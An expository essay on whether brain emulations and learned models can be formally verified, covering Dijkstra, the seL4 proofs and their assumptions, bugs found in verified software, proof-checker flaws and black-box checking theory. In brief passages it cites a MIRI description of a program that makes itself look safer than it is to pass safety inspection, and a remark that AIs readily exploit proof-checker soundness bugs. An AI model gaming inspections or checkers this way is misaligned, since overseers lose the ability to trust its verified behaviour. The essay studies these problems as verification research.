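# Verifying systems whose internal mechanisms are unknown: designed software, brain emulations and learned models

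## The argument that opaque systems cannot be verified

Verifying a computer system means showing that it meets a written statement of what it should do, in every case the statement covers. Engineers have done this for some programs. The best-known is seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers mathematically proved correct. Many people think nobody could do the same for brain emulations or learned models, because nobody knows how they work.

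A brain emulation is a computer model that copies the workings of a brain, such as a fruit fly's, closely enough to behave as the brain does. A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose numerical settings ("parameters") come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. For example, a bank might train a network on past loans and use it to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. Either kind of system might work very well even if its makers can't explain how. According to the argument this section sets out, no amount of testing can verify such a system.

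### Specification, proof and testing

A specification states what a system must or must not do, and is fixed independently of the system. *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, gives a small example. A sequence starts with some value D, and each later value is the result of applying a function f to the one before it. The specification is that the program must find the first value in the sequence that has a certain property. The program sets d to D, then loops, replacing d with f(d) as long as d lacks the property.

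The proof is by induction on the number of passes through the loop. The claim is that after n passes, d holds value n of the sequence (counting D as value 0) and no earlier value has the property. This is true before the first pass, since d is D and there are no earlier values. Suppose it is true after n passes and the loop runs again. The loop runs only if value n lacks the property, and the pass moves d to the next value, so the claim is also true after n + 1 passes. The loop stops only when d has the property, so it stops at the first value that has it, provided the sequence contains one.

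The proof covers every D, every f and every property because it relies on the program's text, not on sample outputs from running it. Proofs about large programs grow too long for a human reader to check reliably, so specialists write them in enough detail for a small program to check every step. These are called machine-checked proofs. Such a proof establishes something about a real machine only if the checker, the hardware and the stated assumptions, together called the trusted base, are right.

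A tester, by contrast, picks inputs, runs the system and looks at the outputs. Dijkstra showed how few of the possible inputs this can cover, using the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but it would need around 10²² years for the 64-bit numbers now in common use. Users of a multiplier still want every product to be right, because they do not know in advance which few they will need.

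Verification also differs from validation, which means showing that the specification, or the system, is what people need. Suppose the bank writes down a lending rule and hires a programmer to turn it into software. Verifying the software means showing that it follows the rule for every possible loan application, while validating it means showing that the rule serves the bank and its customers. The software can therefore pass verification even if the rule is bad.

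### Copying outputs and copying a mechanism

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, terms that people ordinarily use interchangeably, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 framework. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs by any internal means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causal workings behind them, at a chosen level of detail.

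Their example is a large language model (a network trained to continue text) trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the writing and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory trace, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so no amount of training on it would turn the model from a simulation into an emulation.

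A model can count as an emulation and still be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for emulations, covering features such as the accuracy of the wiring and the range of cell types. They treat these criteria as separate from fidelity, the usual word for how closely an emulation matches its original in internal activity and behaviour.

The definition of an emulation doesn't require anyone to understand the workings it copies. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, compare this to someone who knows no architecture and wants a sturdy house. That person may find it easier to copy an existing house than to design a new one that stays up. The replica stands for the same reasons as the original, even if its builder can't state them.

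### Three things called opacity

The phrase "black box" covers several conditions with different remedies. In the simplest, someone withholds the internals. A customer who can query a company's model but cannot obtain its parameters has to rely on black-box testing, which judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. The company could end this kind of opacity by publishing the parameters.

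Publication would not help with a system whose parts are all on view and whose way of producing its behaviour nobody understands. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, collects several descriptions of this condition. Rodvold, in 1999, located the intelligence of a neural network in a collection of numerical weights and connections, and remarked that inspecting them usually tells developers little about why a given result came out. Whitby wrote in 1996 that with software of this type people can know that it works and can test it on a number of cases, but will not typically be able to know exactly how it works. MIRI extended the point to brain emulations. An emulation built in 2013 would have been mostly a black box even though every bit of it sat in a computer,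 open to search tools. (The essay added that neuroscience would probably advance a good deal before anyone built one, and faster still afterwards.)

Size alone can also make a system hard to understand. A person may understand each rule in a rule-based program but be unable to survey a hundred thousand of them at once. MIRI left open how transparency changes with scale, and noted that a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, usually thought easy to read) may be no clearer than a large neural network if it has hundreds of nodes that match no human concept. Dijkstra compared the problem to finding the owner of a telephone number in a printed directory. In his village he only had to scan a few columns, but in a large city it would be a major undertaking, even though each entry is just as easy to read.

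From here on, "opaque" describes a system that can be inspected but is not understood. Philosophers of science use a related term, epistemic opacity. A commercial language model may be secret and enormous as well as opaque, so an argument about one of these properties can easily be mistaken for an argument about another.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

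1. To verify a system is to show that it meets its specification on every input the specification covers.
2. Designed software has a specification, and it has a structure that lets people divide the proof into parts.
3. Behaviour alone, meaning the outputs on whatever inputs somebody has tried, cannot support a claim about every input.
4. Brain emulations and learned models have neither a specification independent of the system nor a structure that anybody understands.
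5. Therefore people can only test brain emulations and learned models. They cannot verify them.

The opening premise is a definition, and its standard is deliberately so high that a system does not meet it just by giving the right answer a billion times.

The premise about designed software rests on the way programmers build large programs out of small ones. Whoever writes the main program relies on what each component does without having to think about how it does it. A proof can be divided in the same way, first establishing what each component does and then using only those results to reason about the whole. Dijkstra argued that confidence in the whole program requires near certainty about each component, because if each of N components is right with probability p, the program is right with a probability of roughly pᴺ. With a thousand components, each 99% likely to be right, the chance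 that the whole program is right is about one in 23,000.

The premise about behaviour generalises the multiplier example. Dijkstra argued that as long as people treat a mechanism as a black box, they can only sample its behaviour and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

The fourth premise is that there is neither an independent specification nor an understood structure, and either absence alone would block verification. Without an independent specification, there is nothing to verify the system against, however well people understand it. The bank's network was trained on examples of past decisions, which do not specify the right decision in a case unlike any of them. The obvious requirement for an emulation is that it behave as the original brain would, but nobody has a written account of how that brain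 would behave. Without an understood structure, people can check only the system's behaviour, even if they have a perfect specification, and according to the premise about behaviour this is not enough.

The last inference also requires a premise missing from the list, that only someone's understanding of the mechanism can provide evidence about all inputs. Without this premise, the argument does not rule out a proof that uses the system's internals without explaining them.

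The argument also holds that understanding a system's design beforehand restores confidence in it. On this view, people who knew how a system would work before they built it have grounds for trusting it that are not available to people who find or grow a working system and then examine it.

### Early statements

The steps of this argument appear in the early literature, but none of the works below sets out all five, and most of their authors did not commit to a conclusion this strong.

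Dijkstra made a similar argument about software in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. He recommended that programmers stop looking for ways to establish the correctness of arbitrary existing programs and write only "intellectually manageable" ones, which people can understand and justify without excessive reasoning. He thought the number of test cases for software could eventually fall to zero, with correctness shown in advance. He saw no alternative, because once programmers no longer understand a product, they will never make it reliable. This is close to the claim that opaque systems cannot be verified, although Dijkstra was discussing ordinary programs and circuits.

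Engineers worried about safety-critical uses extended the argument to learned systems. Nusser, whom MIRI quoted at length, wrote in 2009 that specialists distrust neural networks even when they are very accurate on the available data, because it is not feasible to prove that they will perform well on every combination of inputs. MIRI presented this as part of "one common view", which holds that black-box testing gives some confidence and that transparency allows further methods of verification. It added caveats about whether the usual sorting of methods into transparent and opaque is sound.

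The mortgage example comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft of a chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2014. A rejected applicant sues a bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which is a readable series of questions, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that AI algorithms should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. They were writing about explaining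 decisions and did not claim that neural networks can never be verified.

Later in the chapter they turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is competent across many domains, including in situations its designers never foresaw. They wrote that there may be "no local specification of good behavior" for such a system, meaning no simple description of the right actions, so engineers would have to verify what it is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared their position to that of an aircraft engineer who has no idea whether the machine will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures people that the design is very safe. They thought engineers who understood the system's cognitive design might still be able to verify, by inspecting it, that the system was searching for solutions that people would classify as ethical.

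In an August 2014 essay on safety engineering, MIRI argued only that safety engineering will become much harder if advances in AI make algorithms more opaque to human inspection. It quoted Hinchman and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that testing all possible states and all ranges of inputs was becoming impossible for autonomous aircraft and similar systems. MIRI also described a hazard peculiar to intelligent systems: a program whose goals are better served by passing a safety inspection selects actions that make it look safer than it is. The essay calls the human brain "undocumented spaghetti code" to show that people underestimate how complicated their own social instincts are, not to discuss brain emulation. MIRI thought that understanding when and why programs work would allow stronger guarantees, but that even formal proofs about an AGI would provide only especially strong probabilistic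 evidence, because their assumptions are uncertain.

Sotala and Yampolskiy came closest to the full conclusion, in two separate parts of their survey. In one, they wrote that artificial evolution, or simply rewarding a system for the right behaviour, may produce a system that behaves correctly in tests but is not guaranteed to behave safely anywhere else. The processes driving it may be quite unlike those driving a person who behaves the same way. In the other, they called formal verification the only way to achieve high confidence that a system is safe, but allowed that it might be impossible for a requirement such as respect for human values. They still counted systems modelled on the human mind among the more promising long-term options, though they noted that getting the details right might require an extensive understanding of the brain.

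The premise that nobody understands learned models persists. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, and they open by conceding this premise. They write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

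## Proving a designed program correct, and what the proof leaves open

According to premise 2, designed software has a specification and a structure that lets people divide the proof into parts. Some designed programs do have both, though less neatly than the premise suggests. But the proof applies to a description of the program and its machine, and even for a one-line program, the real machine may differ from that description.

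### A one-line program

Suppose a programmer needs the absolute value of a 32-bit integer x, meaning its size without its sign. The specification requires that, for every x, the result is non-negative and equals x or −x. The program returns −x if x is less than zero and returns x otherwise.

The proof has one case for each branch. If x is less than zero, the program returns −x, which is a permitted value and is positive because the negative of a negative number is positive. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is also permitted and is non-negative. Every x falls into one of these cases, so the program always meets its specification.

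But it fails for −2,147,483,648. In the encoding that nearly all computers use, 32-bit integers run from that number up to 2,147,483,647, so the program has no +2,147,483,648 to return. Processors negate a number by flipping all its bits and adding one. The lowest number is a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. Flipping the bits gives a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s, and adding one restores the original pattern. The function therefore returns −2,147,483,648, which is negative. (In the C language things are worse, because the standard does not define the result at all.)

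The faulty step is the remark about negatives of negative numbers, which is true of unbounded mathematical integers but not of the machine's integers. A million random tests would probably have missed the problem too, with about one chance in 4,300 of including the bad input. Testing all 4.3 billion inputs would have found it and would take a modern processor a few seconds. For a program this small, exhaustive testing is better evidence than a proof that assumes unbounded integers.

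A machine-checked proof might not have helped. If the programmer had defined x as an unbounded integer, the checker would have accepted every step. With a 32-bit integer, the proof would have failed in the first branch, and the programmer would have had to exclude the lowest number from the specification, return a 64-bit result, or make some other change.

### The seL4 proof

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible by moving jobs such as controlling devices into ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always follow its specification. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

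The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification sets out what each operation does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated this specification from a prototype they had written in Haskell, a programming language suited to this kind of translation. The lowest level is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed.

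The scheduler decides which thread (a strand of a running program) gets the processor next, and it is defined differently at each level. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread that is ready to run, or else an idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority, and picks the first thread that is ready. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers.

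A refinement proof links each level to the one above by showing that the more abstract version permits everything the more detailed version does. The scheduler is an easy case, because taking the first ready thread from a queue is one way of picking a ready thread. In general, the team defined a relation that matches each state of the detailed version with the abstract states it represents. They then proved that if the two versions are in matching states and the detailed one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that leaves them matching again. It follows, by the same kind of induction as in Dijkstra's loop, that the detailed version never does anything the abstract one rules out.

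The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. In their model, user programs can do anything, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. They wrote even the abstract specification mostly in terms of finite machine words, which avoids the mistake in the absolute-value proof.

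In the proof linking the two specifications, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's state that hold before and after every operation. For example, no two kernel objects overlap in memory, and every reference that the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type. Refinement proofs depend on such facts. The scheduler's queues duplicate information in the threads' records, so the team had to prove that the queues and records always agree. They proved more than 150 invariants, and for each one they had to show that every kernel operation preserves it, including operations unrelated to it.

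| Part of the project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | about 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | about 2 person-years |
| Executable specification, generated from the prototype | 13,000 lines | 3 person-months |
| C code | 8,700 lines | about 2 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
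| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 55,000 lines | under 3 person-years |

The proof came to 200,000 lines, including libraries and generated proofs. It took the team about 20 person-years, about nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

### Where the invariants came from

How seL4 deletes objects shows why the team needed the designers' understanding. Deleting an object is safe only if nothing elsewhere in memory still refers to it, but searching the whole memory each time would be slow. Programs use kernel objects through capabilities, which are tokens that give access to a particular object or region of memory, and the kernel keeps a tree of which capabilities descend from which. Before it reuses a region, the kernel skips the full search and makes one quick check that the region's capability has no children in the tree.

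Klein and colleagues needed a chain of invariants to prove that the kernel can safely delete the objects in the region if the region's capability has no children. If an object still refers to other objects, there is a capability to it somewhere, and any capability to an object in the region must descend from the region's own capability. So if the region's capability has no children, there are no capabilities to the objects in the region, and none of those objects refers to anything else. If object x refers to object y, then y also leads back to x, so nothing can still refer to the objects in the region.

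In the C code, this is a simple comparison of pointers. Someone with only the code could see what it compares but would have to work out why the result makes deletion safe, while the designers already had a reason in mind. Klein and colleagues considered it essential that the verifiers could discuss and rearrange the code with the design team. They also described assertions, checks that programmers write into code, as a useful way for designers to tell verifiers about important invariants. The designers simplified the kernel to keep the proof manageable, for instance by handling interrupts only at a few chosen points.

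The designers' understanding was incomplete, though. The proof linking the two specifications led to about 500 changes in them, roughly half related to bugs in the algorithms or design. Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The C proof uncovered 144 more. Most were simple slips such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

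Somebody had to find the invariants, and the designers' partial knowledge gave the team a head start. People who didn't design a program may also be able to find its invariants, and so may AI models, which now write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs for security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

seL4 fits the other half of premise 2 less well. The team could divide the proof by function, but the invariants had to hold across the whole kernel. When the designers added a new kind of capability for replying to messages, they changed less than 5% of the code. Re-proving the kernel still took about a person-year, because the change broke many invariants. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that a truly minimal microkernel has little internal modularity, because its functions depend so heavily on each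 other. Since the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size, the designers had a strong reason to keep the kernel small. What made the proof possible was a small system with invariants that people could state, more than a neat division into parts.

Researchers have since also proved that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and have calculated the longest its operations can take. According to Heiser, the proofs are now well over a million lines long, though they cover only systems that use a single processor core. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished proving that the C code is correct in a version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, on RISC-V processors. In August it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

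### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

Klein and colleagues wrote that verification "can never be absolute". In their 2009 proof, they assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They also assumed that the kernel managed the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) properly. A later proof checked the compiled code against its source, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

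The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the other assumptions, along with several more, such as that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the model, so a program might still leak a secret through the timing of its actions. The Foundation also assumes that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works, but it considers the other assumptions "much more likely to cause problems".

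In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical bug. On some 32-bit Arm systems, the kernel did not check that a piece of memory was still mapped (connected to a program's address space) before doing cache maintenance on it. A program with enough privileges could use this to crash the system. All previous versions had the bug, including configurations with proofs.

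Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel could never crash if their assumptions held, and noted that their assumption about cache operations was true only if the kernel used those operations correctly. The kernel did not, so it could crash even though the theorem was true. The developers later audited other code that the proofs do not cover and fixed further security problems. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of them.

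### Where bugs in verified software turn up

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked systematically for such failures in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

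Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Verdi's server, for instance, treated the result of a single read from a network connection as a whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar implemented an algorithm that requires a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so users could see a reply without seeing the request that had prompted it.

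Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead the tools to approve incorrect programs. The last two bugs were in the specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but found none. They contrast this with mature unverified systems, which have many such bugs. A correct proof guarantees that any bugs lie outside the verified parts, but the study also found that they were concentrated in small components, typically with only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. This makes it much easier to know what to test, and the researchers built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They cautioned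 that three systems and 16 bugs are small numbers to generalise from.

Evidence from compilers supports the same conclusion. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and spent three years using it to find compiler bugs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

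One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developer had proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in an unverified part of it. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time (reported in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs*, a 2019 post on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog). Random testing could not show that CompCert had no bugs left, but it had found many in the other compilers.

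Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file-compression library, in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked the library with automated testing tools. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the library by declaring contents of several exabytes. The unverified code that reads the file's headers did not check the declared size.

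The agent also found an error in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. This is much the same mistake as in the absolute-value proof, and every proof about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct.

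Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the core that checks each step of a proof (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). A malicious program running inside Lean could use the flaw to get any statement accepted, including 0 = 1. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the forged proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that another bug could make a bogus proof of that theorem appear checked.

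An honest user would be very unlikely to trigger the Collatz flaw by accident, because doing so takes carefully engineered data. The danger is greater when whoever writes the proof has a reason to cheat, or searches for anything the checker will accept. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

### Objections to the idea of proving programs

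Long before these results, some critics argued that program proofs could not deliver what their advocates promised. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought this should not give the programmer much confidence.

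The usual reply is that a machine can check proofs in place of human readers. Probably nobody has read all 200,000 lines of the 2009 seL4 proof, but a proof assistant called Isabelle checked them, and it can also write out its proofs for a small, separate program to check again. People then need to trust the checker instead of each proof, and the social process can test the checker, because many people use it and look for flaws. Lean's developers had a fix within four days of the Collatz forgery. Still, two checkers accepted the forgery, so agreement between checkers is weaker evidence than it might seem.

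De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also doubted that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. Klein and colleagues found that after small local changes, the effort of repairing the proof was roughly proportional to the size of the change. One new operation took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify, but the new reply capabilities took a person-year. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues note in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) that there is still considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical.

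The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he argued that a running program is a physical cause whose effects can be known only through experience, so no proof can guarantee how it will behave. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter criticising the editors for publishing the article. A common reply was that verifiers had only ever claimed to prove that a program meets its specification if the machine behaves as the model describes. Klein and colleagues say much the same about seL4.

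Fetzer and his critics therefore disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe them. But Fetzer's point matters for premise 1. Hardware may fail, so strictly speaking nobody has shown that any physical computer meets its specification on every input. Confidence in seL4 rests partly on experience, just as confidence in an opaque system would. But seL4's developers need experience only to support a short list of assumptions, which they can state and examine one at a time, while someone testing a black box has to rely on experience for everything.

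In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith also argued that a system can go wrong even if its program meets the specification and its hardware works perfectly, because the specification relies on a model of the world. A proof relates the program to that model but doesn't show that the model is accurate. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack when its radar detected the rising moon, which its model had left out.

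The seL4 Foundation likewise warns on its website that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues accepted the cynical remark that a verified program has precisely the same bugs as its specification, but pointed out that seL4's abstract specification is easier to check for mistakes because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code expressed in the same notation. Researchers can also prove that a specification has particular properties, as they did for confidentiality. But as Heiser says, nobody can prove that it has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal.

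Proofs leave more open when people combine verified parts into a larger system. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns in her seL4 Summit keynote that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, 2026).

### VIPER and the word "proved"

In the early 1990s a British company sued over what counts as a proof. The case concerned VIPER, a microprocessor that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a government defence laboratory, had designed for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as the first commercially available microprocessor with a proof that its design was correct.

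The designers had described the chip at several levels, from a top-level specification down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, used a proof assistant to link the highest levels but completed only part of the proof for the next level down. The laboratory relied on simulation and informal argument to connect the gates to the rest. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded in 1990 that nobody had formally verified the whole design.

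Charter Technologies, which had licensed the technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991. It alleged that the ministry had misrepresented the chip by claiming a proof of its design. The dispute turned on whether "proof" can include careful informal reasoning and extensive simulation, as well as formal deduction. If it can, the advertising was defensible. If it requires a complete formal proof from the specification to the gates, VIPER did not have one. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on the matter. (The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted in 1987 that there would be a lawsuit over the nature of mathematical proof.)

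Even a complete proof would not have covered the physical chip. Cohn had warned that a hardware proof relates one model of a device to another, and that nobody can prove anything about the device itself or its designers' intentions. A customer who took "proved" to mean that the chip could not fail would have been wrong under either definition.

Companies still use similar language. Cryspen advertises its cryptographic library, libcrux, as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". Another firm, Symbolic Software, objected in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (February 2026), after submitting four sets of corrections to Cryspen's code, including fixes for security vulnerabilities.

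The seL4 developers deal with this by publishing what they have proved about each version of the kernel. For example, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the C code of the version for 64-bit Intel-type processors follows the specification, but this proof leaves out the fast path, a shortcut for handling common messages. According to the same document, none of the listed proofs covers the kernel's start-up.

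## What behaviour alone can establish

Premise 3, that behaviour on tested inputs cannot support a claim about every input, is true if people know only the system's behaviour. But knowing one modest fact about its internals can make testing conclusive. Even where testing cannot rule out failures, it can show that they are rare.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what people can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs, without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. A machine's state is what it retains from earlier inputs, and it determines how the machine responds to the next one. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, there is a second machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results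 in some other one.

The second machine is easy to design, because it needs only a copy of the first and a counter. Suppose a tester presses 1,000 buttons and records the outputs. The second machine gives the same outputs as the first for those 1,000 presses, then a different output on the next one. Restarting the machine and testing it again does not help, because the counter can restart too and only has to cover the longest run. A machine with a bigger counter would pass a longer experiment.

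In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the generators on a Boeing 787 could all shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter in their control software would overflow. Running the software continuously for 247 days would not have revealed the fault.

### A lock with a six-digit code

Suppose a keypad lock opens only for one six-digit code. In any test that omits that code, it behaves like a lock that never opens. There are a million possible codes, and a tester who has tried 999,999 of them without success still cannot tell which kind of lock it is. Someone who knows the code can show in one attempt that the lock opens, but showing that a lock never opens takes a million attempts.

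Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, used machines of this kind to prove that ruling out a fault in a machine with n states and p possible inputs can take about pⁿ⁻¹ steps, whatever strategy the tester uses. The lock has ten possible inputs and seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six, so the bound is about 10⁶ steps. Each extra digit in the code multiplies this by ten, whereas someone who can see the wiring can read the code directly.

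### What a limit on the number of states adds

Even a million failed attempts to open a lock can't show that it will stay shut unless the tester knows something about its internal mechanism. Without that knowledge, the tester can't rule out that the code has seven digits, or that the lock counts attempts and opens after two million.

Suppose the tester knows that the lock has at most seven states. If any sequence of key presses opens it, the shortest one never puts the lock in the same state twice, because cutting the presses between the two visits would leave a shorter sequence that also works. The shortest sequence therefore passes through at most seven states, which takes at most six presses. So if the tester has tried every six-digit sequence and the lock has stayed shut, these finitely many tests establish that no sequence of any length will open it.

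The same knowledge lets a tester work out everything the machine does. If two machines with at most n states each differ, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. For a seven-state machine with ten keys, that means trying ten trillion sequences of 13 digits.

Testing takes much less work if the tester has a design and only wants to know whether the machine matches it. This is called conformance testing, and M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) worked out how to do it. The tester steers the machine to each state in the design, tries every input there, and then applies further inputs whose outputs show whether the machine ended up in the right state. For a design with seven states and ten keys, this takes a few thousand steps if the machine has no more states than the design. But each extra state the machine might have multiplies the work by about ten, because the tester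 must try every sequence of inputs that could lead through the extra states. Six extra states are enough to hide a six-digit code, and allowing for them makes the test over a million times longer.

Peled and colleagues addressed the harder case where the tester has no design for the machine, only a property it should have, such as never sounding a certain alarm. Their method, black-box checking, builds a model of the machine during the test. Dana Angluin's learning algorithm proposes a small model based on the experiments so far. If the model can violate the property, the tester tries the inputs that cause the violation on the real machine. If the machine also violates the property, the tester has found a real fault. Otherwise, the machine has behaved differently from the model, and the algorithm uses the difference to build a larger model.

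If the model cannot violate the property, the tester runs conformance tests to look for differences between the model and the machine. Each round of tests allows for one more hidden state, up to the known limit. If the machine still matches the model at the limit, it has the property.

The time needed for that last stage grows exponentially with the number of states the machine might have beyond those in the model. Peled and colleagues call combination locks "pathological" and show that in almost all randomly generated machines, a tester can find an existing fault quickly. Being certain that there is no fault still takes exponential time. A machine built to hide something is also not random, and a back door that opens only for a secret password is a combination lock.

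Black-box checking also requires that the tester can reliably restart the machine and knows which inputs it accepts, and that the machine always responds to the same inputs in the same way. If the tester does not know the maximum number of states, the method can run for as long as time allows. If it finds no fault in that time, either the machine is correct or both the machine and its simplest fault exceed a certain size.

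### How far the limit helps

Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. Behaviour can support a claim about every input if people also know a suitable fact about the system's internals, and they can know such a fact without understanding the mechanism. For example, someone might know that a chip has only three bits of memory, and so at most eight states, without knowing how it uses them. But they could not have learned this limit from the chip's behaviour, because by Moore's argument a machine with more states could have produced everything they observed.

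Exhaustive testing depends on such a fact even in simple cases. Trying all 4.3 billion inputs can settle whether the absolute-value program is correct, but only because its code shows that it keeps no memory of earlier calls. Similarly, if Dijkstra's multiplier could retain data from previous multiplications, checking every pair of numbers once would not establish what the circuit would do the second time.

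For most real systems, an upper limit on the number of states is easy to find but too large to be useful. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, and the amount of testing required grows exponentially with the number of states. Peled and colleagues suggest counting only the states that matter for the property in question, which may be far fewer. This requires knowing which states matter, and nobody knows that for a brain emulation or a large neural network.

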